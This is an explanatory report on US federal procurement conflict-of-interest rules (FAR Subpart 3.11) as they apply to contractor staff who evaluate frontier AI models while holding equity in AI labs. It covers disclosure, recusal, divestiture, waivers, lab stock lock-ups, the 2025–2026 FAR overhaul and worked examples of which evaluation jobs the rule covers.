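# Personal Conflict-of-Interest Rules for Government Contractor Staff Who Hold Equity in Frontier AI Labs

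## Who assesses AI models for the government, and how staff come to hold lab equity

When a US federal agency buys an advanced AI system, it often hires contractors to help judge what the system can do, how it fails and whether it suits the agency's work. Some of the people best able to make that judgment used to work for a frontier lab, a company that develops the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, and they may still own stock or options in it. The Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the main rulebook for purchases by federal agencies, covers the private financial interests of some contractor staff in Subpart 3.11, *Preventing Personal Conflicts of Interest for Contractor Employees Performing Acquisition Functions*.

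In a hypothetical case, a researcher spends two and a half years at a frontier lab and then joins a consulting firm. A federal agency has hired the firm to help it choose between two AI models for its benefits office, one of them from her old lab. The firm's staff will design the tests, run them and recommend a purchase. The firm would like her on the team because she knows how the lab trains its models and where they tend to fail. But she also holds options on the lab's stock, which she cannot sell for now, and a large federal contract could raise the stock's value. This is a problem even if nobody suspects her of cheating. Designing a test involves dozens of small choices, such as which tasks to include, how many attempts to allow and what counts as a failure, and she could favor her old lab slightly in each of them without noticing.

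Which rules apply to her depends first on who employs her.

### Federal staff, contractors' staff and independent evaluators

A model evaluator is a person who tests an AI model's capabilities, risks or safeguards to inform someone else's decision. The best-known federal evaluators work at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a research unit of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). By the end of September 2026, CAISI had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), though many of its documents still use the older name. Labs submit their models to the center voluntarily. By May 2026, when it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier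 AI National Security Testing*. Developers frequently provide versions with safeguards reduced or removed so that evaluators can test the underlying capability. Evaluators from other agencies may also take part.

CAISI is small, with a budget that the Associated Press, in *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026), put at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. The AP also reported that it had no permanent leader. NIST's *Careers at CAISSI* described six teams at the end of September, none of which was hiring. People hired there become federal employees, and a criminal statute bars them from official work that would affect their own finances unless an exemption applies.

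An agency that wants more staff can hire a firm. The firm pays and assigns its employees and answers to the agency for their work, even when they sit in the agency's own building. Consultancies are the familiar example, but contractors also run most of the Energy Department's national laboratories. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists the department among the agencies with which CAISI coordinates evaluations. The laboratory contractors are companies, universities and nonprofits, and a scientist at Los Alamos or Lawrence Livermore who tests a model is employed by one of them.

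FAR Subpart 3.11 covers contractor employees who advise on or help with planning, awarding, managing or ending federal contracts, called "acquisition support" below. The rule is limited to this work because of the concept of an "inherently governmental" function, which is work so closely tied to the public interest that only federal officials may do it, such as choosing the winning bidder. Contractors may do work that closely supports these functions, such as drafting the selection criteria or scoring bids, and Subpart 3.11 governs the employees who do it.

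Model testing and purchasing used to be fairly separate, but they are becoming more connected. In March 2026 CAISI agreed to help the General Services Administration, which buys for other agencies, develop ways to evaluate models on USAi, a platform where agencies can try out and adopt AI systems (NIST, *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science*, 2026). The agreement also covers guidelines for assessing a model before an agency deploys it. Evaluators who do this work are much closer to purchasing decisions than colleagues who test whether an unreleased model could help someone make bioweapons.

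Independent evaluators have no federal contract for the work. They include two nonprofits, the prominent METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) and SecureBio, which tests what models can do in biology. Labs give them access to the models. Some outsiders now work inside a lab as embedded evaluators, with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic announced such an arrangement in September 2026 with Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consultancy Accenture, in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). OpenAI followed in November with four organizations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. There is dispute over how similar to employees OpenAI's assessors will be. According to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), one critic pointed out that none of them can read the company's internal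 Slack messages. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reported that OpenAI can in many cases approve each member of the assessors' teams.

AI labs generally choose who evaluates their models. The Federation of American Scientists complained in *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) that safety claims still rest on the companies' own tests or on vendors they select. No agency buys anything in these arrangements, so the FAR's contract clauses do not apply to the evaluators, and their own organizations' policies mostly determine what stock they may hold.

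People do not always stay in one of these positions. CAISI takes guest researchers and collaborates with nonprofits as well as hiring, according to NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI*. It also signs cooperative research and development agreements, under which the government and an outside body do research together. Its partners include the nonprofit OpenMined, according to NIST, and the company Scale AI. Scale and CAISI built DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm, and Scale then tested roughly 30 frontier models on it, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. The FAR does not cover such an agreement because it is joint research and not a purchase of services. Scale's researchers therefore helped build a benchmark for the government without being federal staff or subject to Subpart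 3.11.

### Personal and organizational conflicts

The researcher in the hypothetical case has a personal conflict of interest, which the FAR defines as a financial interest, activity or relationship that could impair an individual's impartial work for the government. The definition includes the holdings of close family and household members, so a husband's shares in the lab would raise the same question as her own. It excludes a de minimis interest, one too small to impair her impartiality.

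An organizational conflict of interest arises from the contractor firm's own business. Accenture is a current example, though its arrangement is with a lab, not an agency. It evaluates Anthropic's models from the inside and, under another partnership, promotes Anthropic's AI tools to businesses, so a harsh evaluation could reduce Accenture's sales. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* noted that the two companies' press releases did not mention the potential conflict. When asked, Accenture pointed to the press releases.

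A firm's conflict of interest is separate from its employee's, so removing one does not remove the other. If Accenture ended its sales partnership with Anthropic, an Accenture evaluator who owned Anthropic shares would still own them. An agency can usually find out who a firm's big customers are by asking the firm or reading the news, but neither the agency nor the firm can see what an employee holds in her brokerage account unless she tells them.

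METR has disclosed both organizational and personal ties to the labs. In one report, according to NPR, it acknowledged that its access to unreleased models and free computing power gives the organization a reason to stay on cordial terms with the labs. It added that some people on the project had close personal relationships with AI company staff and that it shares a research center with some lab employees. These personal ties need not involve money. METR also said that it takes no other payment from AI companies or their employees.

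### How equity outlasts the job

Frontier labs pay researchers partly in equity, or ownership in the company, which can take several forms. A stock option is a right to buy a share later at a price the company fixes at the outset, so it is worth using only if the share price rises above that price. Restricted stock consists of real shares that the company can take back if the holder leaves too early. A restricted stock unit is a promise to deliver a share once certain conditions are met. At private companies, one of those conditions is often a sale of the company or a stock-market listing, so a former employee may wait years for shares she has already earned.

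Staff earn their equity over time, which is called vesting. On a common four-year schedule, a quarter of the grant vests after the first twelve months and the rest vests monthly. Suppose the researcher received options on 10,000 shares at $20 each and left after 30 months. She keeps options on 6,250 shares and loses the rest. Those 6,250 are vested equity, which the holder keeps after leaving the company. Many companies give a leaver about three months to use vested options, though some allow years. To use hers, she must pay $125,000, and perhaps tax as well, for shares she may be unable to sell. If the lab's latest investors paid $80 a share, she has a paper gain of $375,000, which is hardly de minimis for most people on a salary.

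A staff member who holds shares in an unlisted lab cannot simply sell them, because they have no open market. Under US securities law, such shares are generally "restricted securities", a term unrelated to vesting. The holder may sell them to the public only after registration or under an exemption, according to *shares eligible for future sale*, the law firm Cooley's model text for company prospectuses. The company's agreements usually also give it the right to refuse a transfer or to buy the shares first. Holders ordinarily sell through a tender offer, in which the company or an investor offers to buy a limited number of shares at a set price within a few weeks. The company decides who may take part, and may exclude former staff or cap how much each person sells. Some Anthropic employees sold part of their holdings to investors before the company went public, according to the news report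 *Anthropic Confidentially Files for What Could Be the Largest IPO Ever*.

Once a company lists, insiders can sell their shares on the public market, but they normally sign a lock-up first. This is an agreement not to sell for a fixed period after an initial public offering (IPO), the first sale of a company's shares to the public. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. Lock-ups and similar agreements cover about 15.5 billion of its shares, according to a fund manager's calculation from the prospectus in MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026). That total includes shares still to come from options, restricted stock units and convertible notes. Up to 315 million shares belonging to directors other than the founders, officers, and current and former employees and consultants became free to sell on the first day. Further batches follow on 15 December, 5 January,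 19 January and 2 February, and a much larger one after the annual results. The last general releases come within a year of the prospectus, according to the schedule reproduced in Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry*. The seven co-founders must hold most of their stock for up to 365 days, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic falls up to 7% as insider selling fears grow*.

Current Anthropic staff also face limits on when they can sell. They could sell 10 percent of their shares on the day of the IPO and may sell another 35 percent after the first quarterly results. After that they must use a trading plan that fixes the number of shares, the price and the date in advance, and Anthropic requires many of them to wait 60 days between making the plan and the first sale, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday*. So a person who left Anthropic for a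 federal contractor in late November 2026 might have been able to sell a little of her stock immediately but would have had to wait to sell most of it. Someone who left Google DeepMind with vested stock in Google's parent, Alphabet, would not have to wait, because those shares trade every weekday.

### The four remedies

Disclosure means telling the employer about the interest, and telling the agency either directly or through the employer. Under the Federal Acquisition Regulation, a contractor must collect a disclosure from each covered employee (roughly, a contractor employee who does acquisition support) when it first assigns her to the task, and she must update it if her circumstances change. Disclosure lets someone else check her work or reassign her, but it doesn't change the value of her options.

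Recusal means staying out of a task because of a personal interest in its result. The researcher might test only the rival's model, but this helps very little when the two models are being compared, because a low score for the rival benefits her old lab as much as a high score of its own. Full recusal removes her from the whole comparison, and the firm loses the person who knew where to look for problems.

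Divestiture means selling or giving up the interest that causes the conflict. It is the only one of the four that ends the financial stake, though Subpart 3.11 does not mention it by name. An evaluator with locked shares may be unable to sell them this year at any price, and selling through a private tender depends on the lab's goodwill, which puts her in an awkward position. She can still surrender the equity for nothing, but few people would do that for a consulting assignment.

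A waiver is an authorized official's written decision to let a person work despite a conflict. For contractor staff under the FAR, that official is the head of the contracting activity, a senior purchasing manager, who may grant a waiver only in exceptional circumstances and may attach conditions. The expert keeps the equity while doing the work, and the government knowingly accepts the risk.

These rules assume that conflicted staff are rare and that the firm can quickly replace them. It is unclear whether the rules can work when many of the people who understand frontier models have a stake in the companies that make them. The head of one nonprofit told NPR that the evaluation field consists of a few dozen organizations worldwide. Robin Bloomfield, a British safety specialist who has worked on AI evaluations for his government, told NPR that people with the right expertise will probably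 have crossed paths with the labs. Having government employees do the work does not avoid the problem. Newly qualified PhDs who join AI companies often receive twice the pay cap that applies to most government workers, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda*. Equity that top researchers hold in private companies also complicates hiring them into government.

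## How FAR Subpart 3.11 works

Until 2011 the FAR contained little about the private finances of contractors' staff. Federal officials who owned shares in a bidder generally could not help choose the winner, but most ethics statutes that bind officials do not apply to consultants who score the same bids. In March 2008 the Government Accountability Office (GAO) sent the Senate Armed Services Committee a report titled *Defense Contracting: Additional Personal Conflict of Interest Safeguards Needed for Certain DoD Contractor Employees*. Congress then passed section 841 of the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2009, now 41 U.S.C. 2303, which required a rule on these conflicts.

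Section 841 requires contractors whose staff do acquisition support to screen those staff for personal conflicts of interest and prevent the conflicts they find. Contractors must also stop staff from profiting from nonpublic information, check compliance, discipline offenders and report violations. Congress left the details to the Office of Federal Procurement Policy, which sets purchasing policy for the executive branch. The office worked with the two councils that draft the FAR, one for civilian agencies and one for defense. The councils proposed the rule in November 2009. The Federal Acquisition Regulation notice of 2 November 2011 announced the final rule, which took effect on 2 December 2011. Subpart 3.11 contains the instructions to agencies, and clause 52.203-16 is the text that an agency puts into a contract to bind the contractor.

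### The work that the rule covers

The rule attaches to tasks and not to job titles. A contractor employee comes under it if she supports a federal agency, or gives it advice or recommendations, in any of the eight activities in Subpart 3.11 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation:

1. planning purchases;
2. deciding what to buy, including writing the statement of work;
3. writing or approving contract documents, such as requirements, incentive plans and evaluation criteria;
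4. evaluating proposals;
5. awarding contracts;
6. administering contracts, which includes giving technical direction, rating the contractor's performance, and accepting or rejecting what it delivers;
7. terminating contracts;
8. deciding whether a contractor's costs are reasonable and whether the government should pay them.

These activities span a purchase from planning to final billing and include much technical work. An engineer who helps an agency write the requirements for a radar is doing the third activity. If she later tests the delivered radar and recommends that the agency reject it, she is doing the sixth. One commenter wanted to limit the rule to staff who directly support an agency's buying office. The councils refused because the statute covers everyone who does this kind of work for an agency, including people who don't support that office. Other commenters wanted to remove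 the word "supporting" from the definition. The councils answered that without it, the rule would imply that contractors were doing inherently governmental work themselves, which the law forbids.

Some respondents thought that certain organizations should be exempt, including the federally funded research and development centers that outside bodies run for the Defense Department. The councils declined to exclude such centers. The Energy Department's national laboratories belong to the same general category, so a laboratory's status as a research center does not by itself exempt it from the rule.

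A covered employee is usually someone who does this work and is employed by the contractor. The 2009 Federal Acquisition Regulation proposal also covered subcontractors' employees, consultants, partners and sole proprietors, and commenters complained that a lead contractor would have to answer for people it could not discipline. The councils then made each firm responsible for its own staff, with one exception. A self-employed subcontractor who does the work personally counts as a covered employee of the firm that hired him, because he has no separate employer to receive his disclosure.

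An agency omits the clause when it contracts directly with a self-employed person who does all the acquisition support alone. The councils reasoned that this person is the contractor, so the FAR's separate rules on organizational conflicts apply. The agency therefore has to use those rules to ask about the person's shares.

### The interests that count

A personal conflict of interest exists if an interest "could impair" the employee's impartiality, so nobody has to show that it did. The definition covers the finances of the employee, her close family and her household; other jobs and financial relationships, including negotiations for a future job; and gifts, including travel. An employee who is discussing a position with a bidder therefore has a potential conflict even if the bidder hasn't paid her anything.

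The FAR then gives examples of financial interests: pay and fees; consulting work, including seats on scientific advisory boards; honoraria; research funding; stocks, bonds and partnership shares; real estate; patents and copyrights; and business ownership and "investment interests" generally. The list does not name stock options, but the councils added the words "for example" to make clear that it is open-ended. The only express exclusion is for diversified mutual funds. An employee whose retirement savings are in a fund that owns shares in a bidder and hundreds of other companies does not have to disclose that investment, but she would have to disclose bidder shares held directly in her retirement account.

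The listed sources of conflict do not include a former job, but they clearly include ties that continue after the job ends, such as stock. One commenter asked the councils to extend the definition to conflicts arising from earlier work on government purchases, but the final definition does not mention them.

Several commenters wanted the councils to borrow the definitions that apply to federal employees. The councils took some of the language but deliberately chose a different test. A federal official's impartiality is judged by how her circumstances would look to a reasonable person. The FAR test concerns the contractor's obligations to the government and depends on whether the interest could impair the employee's work. In practice, the firm's own opinion of its employee replaces the reasonable person's view.

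The 2009 proposal had no exclusion for small holdings. After a commenter asked for one, the councils excluded de minimis interests that would not impair the employee's impartiality. They set no dollar or percentage threshold and described this as flexibility. The wording is close to circular, because a firm can't apply the exclusion without first deciding whether the interest would impair the employee's impartiality, which is the question it started with.

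Suppose an employee who earns $150,000 a year owns $12,000 of stock in a large public company that is bidding for a $40 million contract. Her firm might decide that this is not a conflict because the contract would hardly affect the share price. Another firm might decide that it is, because she has about a month's pay invested in the company. Both could defend their decision under the rule, and neither would have to check it with the agency.

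The commenter who asked for an exclusion of small holdings also wanted the rule to apply only if the employee knew of the conflict. The councils did not add this condition, but they acknowledged that nobody can apply the test until it is clear whose interests a purchase may affect. An employee may truthfully report no conflict early in planning a purchase, then have one when the bids arrive.

### Disclosure, reassignment and confidentiality

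Each covered employee makes a disclosure when starting a task. In the 2009 draft, this disclosure was a general financial statement. More than half of the respondents commented on screening. Some called it onerous, and others warned that employers would gain "unprecedented insight into employee private financial data" and could use it when negotiating pay.

The councils held that the integrity of government purchasing outweighed these concerns, but they narrowed the duty so that employees have to disclose only the interests that the task might affect. They also suggested a simple way to comply, in which the firm lists the organizations that the work affects and each employee either reports a conflict or confirms that she has none. The firm then learns only about her holdings in those organizations. The weakness of this method is that the list may be incomplete. If it names only the bidders,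 an employee who owns shares in a bidder's main supplier, or in a company that owns a fifth of the bidder, can truthfully report nothing.

The proposal would also have required staff to update their disclosures at least once a year. The councils dropped this after commenters pointed to inconsistencies in the draft. Under the final rule, an employee makes a new disclosure for each new task and otherwise updates it only if her circumstances change in a way that might create a new conflict with her current task. The councils thought the update requirement also addressed the concern that staff might sell shares to pass the screening and then buy them back, because the repurchase would require an update.

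This takes less work than an annual form, but it doesn't regularly prompt the employee to review her finances. She has to notice on her own that an inheritance, her husband's new job or a holding that has tripled in value bears on her work, and then remember to report it.

If the disclosure turns up a conflict, the contractor may not let the employee do the task unless it can satisfactorily prevent or mitigate the conflict in consultation with the agency. Contractors usually give the task to somebody else. One commenter pointed out that a firm could do this without telling the agency, but the councils saw no problem with this because managing staff is the contractor's job. An agency may therefore never learn that an expert it expected on a project had a stake in one of the bidders, and it has no particular need to know once she is off the work.

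The contractor must also forbid every covered employee, including those with no financial conflict, to use nonpublic information from government work for personal gain, and must have each of them sign a non-disclosure agreement. These agreements often last indefinitely or until the information becomes public. Nonpublic information includes the government's own secrets and those of third parties, such as a bidder's technical data. One commenter wanted the government to mark all such information in writing, but the councils thought this too burdensome and expected staff to presume that information is not public unless the facts clearly indicate otherwise.

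The contractor must also tell covered employees to avoid even the appearance of a conflict. Several commenters found this too vague to follow, and one proposed that each industry's norms set the standard. The councils rejected the idea and noted that federal employees have the same duty. They added that the rule does not require anyone to report an appearance of conflict. The agency therefore relies on the contractor's training and the employee's conscience for this part of the rule.

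### The contractor as judge

The system's most important feature is that the contractor collects the disclosures and evaluates them. One commenter suggested that the contracting officer, the federal official who signs and manages the contract, review them with help from subject experts. The councils replied that contracting officers do not have that responsibility and that each contractor should decide how to review its own staff. The commenter also wanted employees to certify that their disclosures were accurate and complete. The councils cited a law that bars new certification requirements in the FAR unless a statute calls for them or the head of federal procurement policy approves them in writing.

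The councils also rejected a standard government disclosure form, mandatory training programs and a requirement to put a senior person in charge, because each would have reduced contractors' flexibility. Both a large consultancy with an ethics department and a 20-person firm that uses a spreadsheet can comply.

The expected workload helps explain this choice. The 2009 proposal estimated that the rule would cover 250,000 employees of 10,000 contractors and produce 360,000 disclosure records a year. It allowed about ten minutes to review each record, or 61,200 hours a year in total. Few contracting offices would have wanted that work. Ten minutes is also short for a difficult case, such as options in a private company whose value outsiders don't know.

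Contractors must generally keep records for three years after the final payment, and if the contract contains the usual audit clauses, the agency and the Comptroller General, who heads the GAO, may inspect them. Normally, though, the agency learns about an employee's finances only if the firm reports a violation or asks for permission to keep a conflicted person on the work. A firm that wrongly decides a holding is de minimis has no reason to do either. It also has a motive to treat the holding as de minimis, because it bills the government for the employee's time and may have won the contract partly on her expertise.

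### Violations

The Federal Acquisition Regulation clause *Preventing Personal Conflicts of Interest* (2026) gives three examples of employee violations, none of which is owning stock: failing to disclose a conflict, using nonpublic information for personal gain, and breaking a non-disclosure agreement.

The contractor must report a violation to the contracting officer as soon as it identifies one, describe what happened and propose a response. It describes its corrective steps in follow-up reports. Commenters objected that a contractor could not investigate a problem and report it in full at the same time. The councils explained that a contractor has "identified" a violation only after it has investigated enough to confirm it. The contracting officer decides whether the contractor has resolved the matter, and consults the agency's lawyers if it has not.

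Several agencies wanted reports to go to their inspectors general as well. The councils saw no reason to involve a third party unless someone had broken federal criminal law, in which case another clause already requires a report. They treated other violations as contract problems that the firm should handle first and the contracting officer second. Under Subpart 3.11, the employee faces only discipline from her employer, while a federal official who takes part in a decision in which they have a financial stake may face prosecution.

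The contractor is liable for its own failures, not for its employees' dishonesty. If it screened an employee properly and she lied about her shares, it has not broken the clause, as long as it reports her when it finds out. The 2009 draft listed penalties for contractors, from suspended payments to debarment (a ban on winning new federal contracts). The councils had not meant to create new remedies, and they deleted the list after a commenter argued that agencies already had adequate ones for breach of contract.

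The drafters could not measure how often employees break such rules. For the final rule, they estimated 22 violations a year among all covered employees, up from ten in the proposal. They derived the estimate from the rate at which agencies refer federal employees' violations to the Justice Department. That rate is a weak guide to a system in which firms check their own staff, because federal employees have government ethics officers and face criminal penalties.

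### Mitigation and waiver

Section 841 did not specifically provide for exceptions, but the councils added them. A contractor that cannot satisfactorily prevent a conflict may ask the agency to accept a mitigation plan or waive the requirement. Under a mitigation plan, the employee keeps both the interest and the work, with safeguards. For example, a colleague might check all her scores, or she might advise on technical points and leave the scoring to others.

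A request for an exception goes through the contracting officer to the head of the contracting activity, and it must include any mitigation the contractor proposes. To grant the exception, the head of the activity must determine in writing that it is in the government's best interest, and may not delegate the decision. If the agency imposes conditions, the contractor must either comply with them and make the employee comply, or remove the employee from the contract.

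One commenter wanted to stop limiting exceptions to "exceptional circumstances", and another wanted no exceptions at all. The councils kept exceptions because banning them could hurt the government, but they kept the decision at a high level so that exceptions would stay rare. They rejected a suggestion to let the chief of a contracting office approve mitigation plans.

The drafters expected about 450 requests for exceptions a year, or fewer than two for every thousand covered employees. They did not define "exceptional circumstances", and the FAR does not require the agency to publish its decision or to consider the size of the employee's stake. An official could reasonably find that a shortage of experts without conflicts qualifies. If that shortage affected most of the field, exceptions would become routine, and a senior official would have to approve each one.

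The text is also slightly confusing about mitigation. One paragraph of the clause implies that a contractor can mitigate a conflict in consultation with the agency, but the next allows mitigation plans only in exceptional circumstances and with the agreement of the head of the contracting activity. The councils' answers to commenters support the stricter reading. They wrote that a contractor needs approval for a mitigation plan, so a cautious firm would ask before relying on one.

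### Which contracts carry the clause

An agency uses clause 52.203-16 if the contract requires contractor employees to do acquisition support and exceeds the simplified acquisition threshold, the value up to which agencies may use quicker purchasing procedures. If only part of the contract involves such support, the clause applies only to that part. For example, a firm that runs an agency's help desk and scores bids under the same contract has to screen only the employees who score bids.

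The 2009 draft applied the clause to subcontracts above $100,000, and the 2011 rule raised this to $150,000. A commenter had asked for the subcontract rule to refer to the threshold without naming a sum, but the councils preferred a fixed number so that a contract's terms would not change partway through. The present clause, dated June 2020, names no sum and uses the threshold the FAR sets on the date of the subcontract award.

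Subcontracts above the threshold must include the clause if the subcontractor's employees will do acquisition support. The draft covered subcontracts under which they "may" do so. Each subcontractor then screens its own people and passes the clause down in turn. The lead contractor doesn't see the disclosures made to its subcontractors unless the subcontractors agree to share them.

Agencies place task orders under existing long-term contracts. The councils' transitional rule required agencies to offer to add the clause to those contracts, and a contractor that refused could receive no further orders.

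The largest gap is the exemption for commercial purchases. In 2011 the councils amended another part of the FAR to make clear that section 841 does not apply to contracts for commercial items, which are roughly goods and services of a kind that sellers also offer to private customers. Subpart 3.11 does not mention this exemption. Many consulting and testing services have private customers. If an agency buys them as commercial services, section 841 does not require the clause, even though the consultants may do the same work as covered employees elsewhere and hold the same stock. In 2014 the councils proposed a wider rule for contractor staff, which a later section covers.

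### The FAR overhaul of 2025 and 2026

On 15 April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14275, *Restoring Common Sense to Federal Procurement*, which called for limiting the FAR to provisions required by statute or needed for sound purchasing. The Federal Acquisition Regulatory Council (FAR Council) began by releasing model text for each part. It released the text for Part 3, which contains Subpart 3.11, on 11 September 2025. The law firm Schwabe (2025) described the changes to Part 3 as mainly minor updates with few deletions.

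The model text of Subpart 3.11, *FAR Overhaul*, keeps the codified version's eight activities, definition of a covered employee, list of financial interests, disclosure duties and waiver procedure. The drafters mostly changed "shall" to "must" and simplified some phrases. For example, a contractor must keep an employee off a task if her conflict cannot be satisfactorily "prevented or reduced", where the codified version has "prevent or mitigate". The model text still sets no dollar threshold for a de minimis interest.

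The FAR Council had to keep the requirements for screening, prevention, oversight, discipline and reporting because Section 841 mandates them and the order it was following preserves whatever a statute requires. It also kept the non-disclosure agreements, the warning about appearances and the waiver procedure, although the 2009 drafters cited no specific statutory command for them.

Because model text does not itself amend the FAR, an agency adopts it through a class deviation, a formal decision to depart from the FAR for a whole category of contracts. The Defense Department, under its new name, the Department of War, did so for Part 3 in *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 3*. From 1 February 2026, its contracting officers must use the model text in place of the codified text until the department rescinds the deviation or the FAR incorporates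 it. The two versions of Subpart 3.11 are so close that defense and civilian contractors have practically the same duties.

The formal amendment began on 23 June 2026, when the FAR Council published the first of its proposed rules. FAR Case 2026-007 covers Part 3 and Part 49, which governs contract termination. The public had 30 days to comment, until 23 July (SBA Office of Advocacy, 2026).

Lawyers who analyzed the proposal paid little attention to Subpart 3.11 because the important changes were elsewhere. An article on the legal news site Mondaq (2026) focused on the deadline for a contractor to claim its costs after the government ends a contract, which would fall from a year to 90 days. The main change in Part 3 concerns how an agency may challenge a bidder's claim that information in its bid is confidential. The proposal keeps the conflict-of-interest rules, according to Greenberg Traurig's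 *Proposed RFO Rule Would Create Procurement Integrity-Specific Process* (2026), and neither analysis describes any change to the duties in Subpart 3.11.

Greenberg Traurig reported that the proposal standardizes the instructions for Part 3 clauses, so that contracting officers can more easily see which ones apply to commercial purchases, and clarifies which clauses contractors must pass down to subcontractors. This would make the commercial exemption harder to overlook, but would not by itself bring anyone new under the rule.

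Public comments are unlikely to change Part 3 much. The FAR Council received roughly 1,600 comments on the model text and published a table of its responses. According to Mondaq, the Council concluded that the policy or its companion guide already addressed the recommendations for Parts 3 and 49.

The FAR Council issued a second group of rewrite proposals on 18 September 2026, and the law firm Wiley expected the last group before the end of the year (*FAR Overhaul Rulemaking*, 2026). The June proposals gave no date for final rules, but Wiley's earlier *FAR Council Begins Rulemaking to Implement FAR Overhaul* (2026) reported that they were widely expected to take effect in 2026. Until a final rule on Part 3 takes effect, the codified Subpart 3.11 remains the regulation, and the model text applies at agencies that have adopted it by deviation.

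The proposals would also require regular reviews of the FAR with public input, at least once every four years, according to OMB (2026), the White House budget office leading the overhaul. Such a review could settle the de minimis level or bring back the annual update, but only Congress can repeal the duty to screen covered employees.

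## Applying the rule to model evaluators: a worked example

Subpart 3.11 does not mention artificial intelligence, so it covers a model evaluator only if her work fits one of the eight activities on its general list and her employer's contract contains clause 52.203-16. As a result, two people could run the same test on the same model and only one might be a covered employee.

### Five evaluation jobs

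The rule applies most clearly to an evaluator who scores models in an agency's competition. Suppose three labs offer an agency an AI assistant, and a contractor's employee tests each model on 500 sample tasks and reports the results. The Federal Acquisition Regulation definition lists "evaluating contract proposals" as an activity and includes "supporting" it as well as advising on it, so she is covered even if a federal official uses her scores to pick the winner without asking her opinion.

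The list also covers writing the tests that a vendor must pass, because it includes developing contractual documents such as requirements and evaluation criteria. If the agency will reject any model that gets fewer than 80 percent of its tax questions right, the person who wrote the questions or proposed the 80 percent has helped develop the criteria. She does this before any lab has bid, but unlike in many purchases, she can make a good guess at which companies her work will affect, because so few make frontier models.

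A harder case is a benchmark, or standard set of test questions, that someone writes for general research and an agency later copies into a purchase. Under the *FAR Overhaul* text on federal officials who take part in purchases, general scientific work with no direct tie to a specific purchase does not usually count as substantial participation, "even if that work later becomes part of a procurement". Subpart 3.11 has no equivalent sentence for contractor staff. A firm could reasonably apply the same idea to its staff, but it would be guessing that the subpart allows this.

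Acceptance testing of a purchased model supports contract administration, which includes "accepting or rejecting contractor products or services". Vendors update AI models often, so this testing may continue as long as the agency uses the product. The General Services Administration (GSA) has drafted a contract clause that would give the government the right to evaluate a vendor's AI system for bias, truthfulness, safety and unrequested ideological content, according to FedScoop's *GSA, NIST team up to evaluate AI before agency deployments*. A contractor's employee who ran those tests would be helping an agency judge a vendor's performance, which is also part of contract administration.

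Testing a model for dangers on CAISI's behalf, when no purchase is planned, appears to fall outside the list. When NIST announced its voluntary agreements with labs in May 2026, it said they were meant to share information, encourage voluntary product improvements and help the government understand AI capabilities and international competition. A contractor's employee who checks whether an unreleased model can write working malware is not helping to plan, award or manage a purchase from the lab. Her stock options in that lab could still affect her judgment, but Subpart 3.11 does not require anyone to ask about them.

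The answer could change if an agency uses the results to buy something. CAISI's status as a research unit does not matter, because the 2011 rule's drafters refused to limit the rule to staff who directly support buying offices. CAISI's agreement with GSA extends to tools for measuring models' performance after deployment and other resources for federal AI procurement (Smith, 2026, *GSA, CAISI Partner to Advance Federal AI Evaluation*). The two agencies also plan checklists that other agencies can adopt. A contractor's employee who drafts such a checklist is arguably helping agencies decide what to buy, though no particular purchase exists yet.

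The rule is less clear if she tests a model for malware skills and GSA later consults her results when it chooses models for its platform. Contractor staff disclose their interests when they start a task, and Subpart 3.11 has no procedure for an agency that finds a new use for finished work. The FAR overhaul did not settle the question. The Commerce Department, which houses CAISI, adopted the overhaul's Part 3 in *PM 2026-06 FAR RFO Deviation* (2025), which describes that part as retained with minimal deletions.

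CAISI also buys services for its own use, which can bring people under the rule for a different reason. Hansen reported in *NIST Seeks Industry to Host AI Models for National Security Reviews* that in early 2026 NIST looked for companies to host open-weight models (models whose developers publish them for anyone to run) so that CAISI could test them. Another contractor's employee who helped NIST choose the host would be a covered employee, and the relevant holdings would be in the hosting companies. The host's own staff would probably not be covered, because they would run the models without advising on any purchase. Yet a careless setup can make a model look worse than it is, and a technician at the host might own shares in a competing lab.

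An evaluator who works inside a lab and is paid by it also appears to fall outside Subpart 3.11, because there is no federal contract and she is not supporting an agency. This remains true if the lab includes her findings in a bid, since she has then helped the bidder rather than the agency. If her employer also holds an agency contract, the rule covers only her acquisition support on that contract.

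### Purchases and agreements outside the rule

An evaluator who does one of the listed jobs can still fall outside the clause because of the exemption for commercial purchases in Subpart 12.5 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation. The exemption depends on the contract under which the evaluator works. People who help an agency choose a chatbot that millions of private customers use can still be covered employees if their own firm has a noncommercial contract. If the agency instead hires that firm for a standard commercial testing service, the exemption applies. Coverage therefore depends on how the contracting officer classifies the service, a decision that may have nothing to do with conflicts of interest.

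Many consulting firms sell their services through GSA's Multiple Award Schedule, a set of standing contracts for commercial products and services. An agency could therefore order both an AI system and the services of the people who test it through the same program, and neither order would normally include the clause. The agency could still try to negotiate its own conflict terms with the testing firm.

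The Defense Department went further from ordinary contracting in a project called Mystic Depot. Its Defense Innovation Unit asked companies for an evaluation harness, software that connects to AI models, tests them and reports the results. ExecutiveGov's *DOW, ODNI Seek AI Evaluation Harness, Benchmark Proposals* reports that the unit also wanted methods for writing benchmarks for unclassified, secret and top secret work. The unit used a commercial solutions opening, a procedure for buying new commercial technology through short proposals. It commonly uses this procedure to make "other transactions", agreements that the FAR does not govern.

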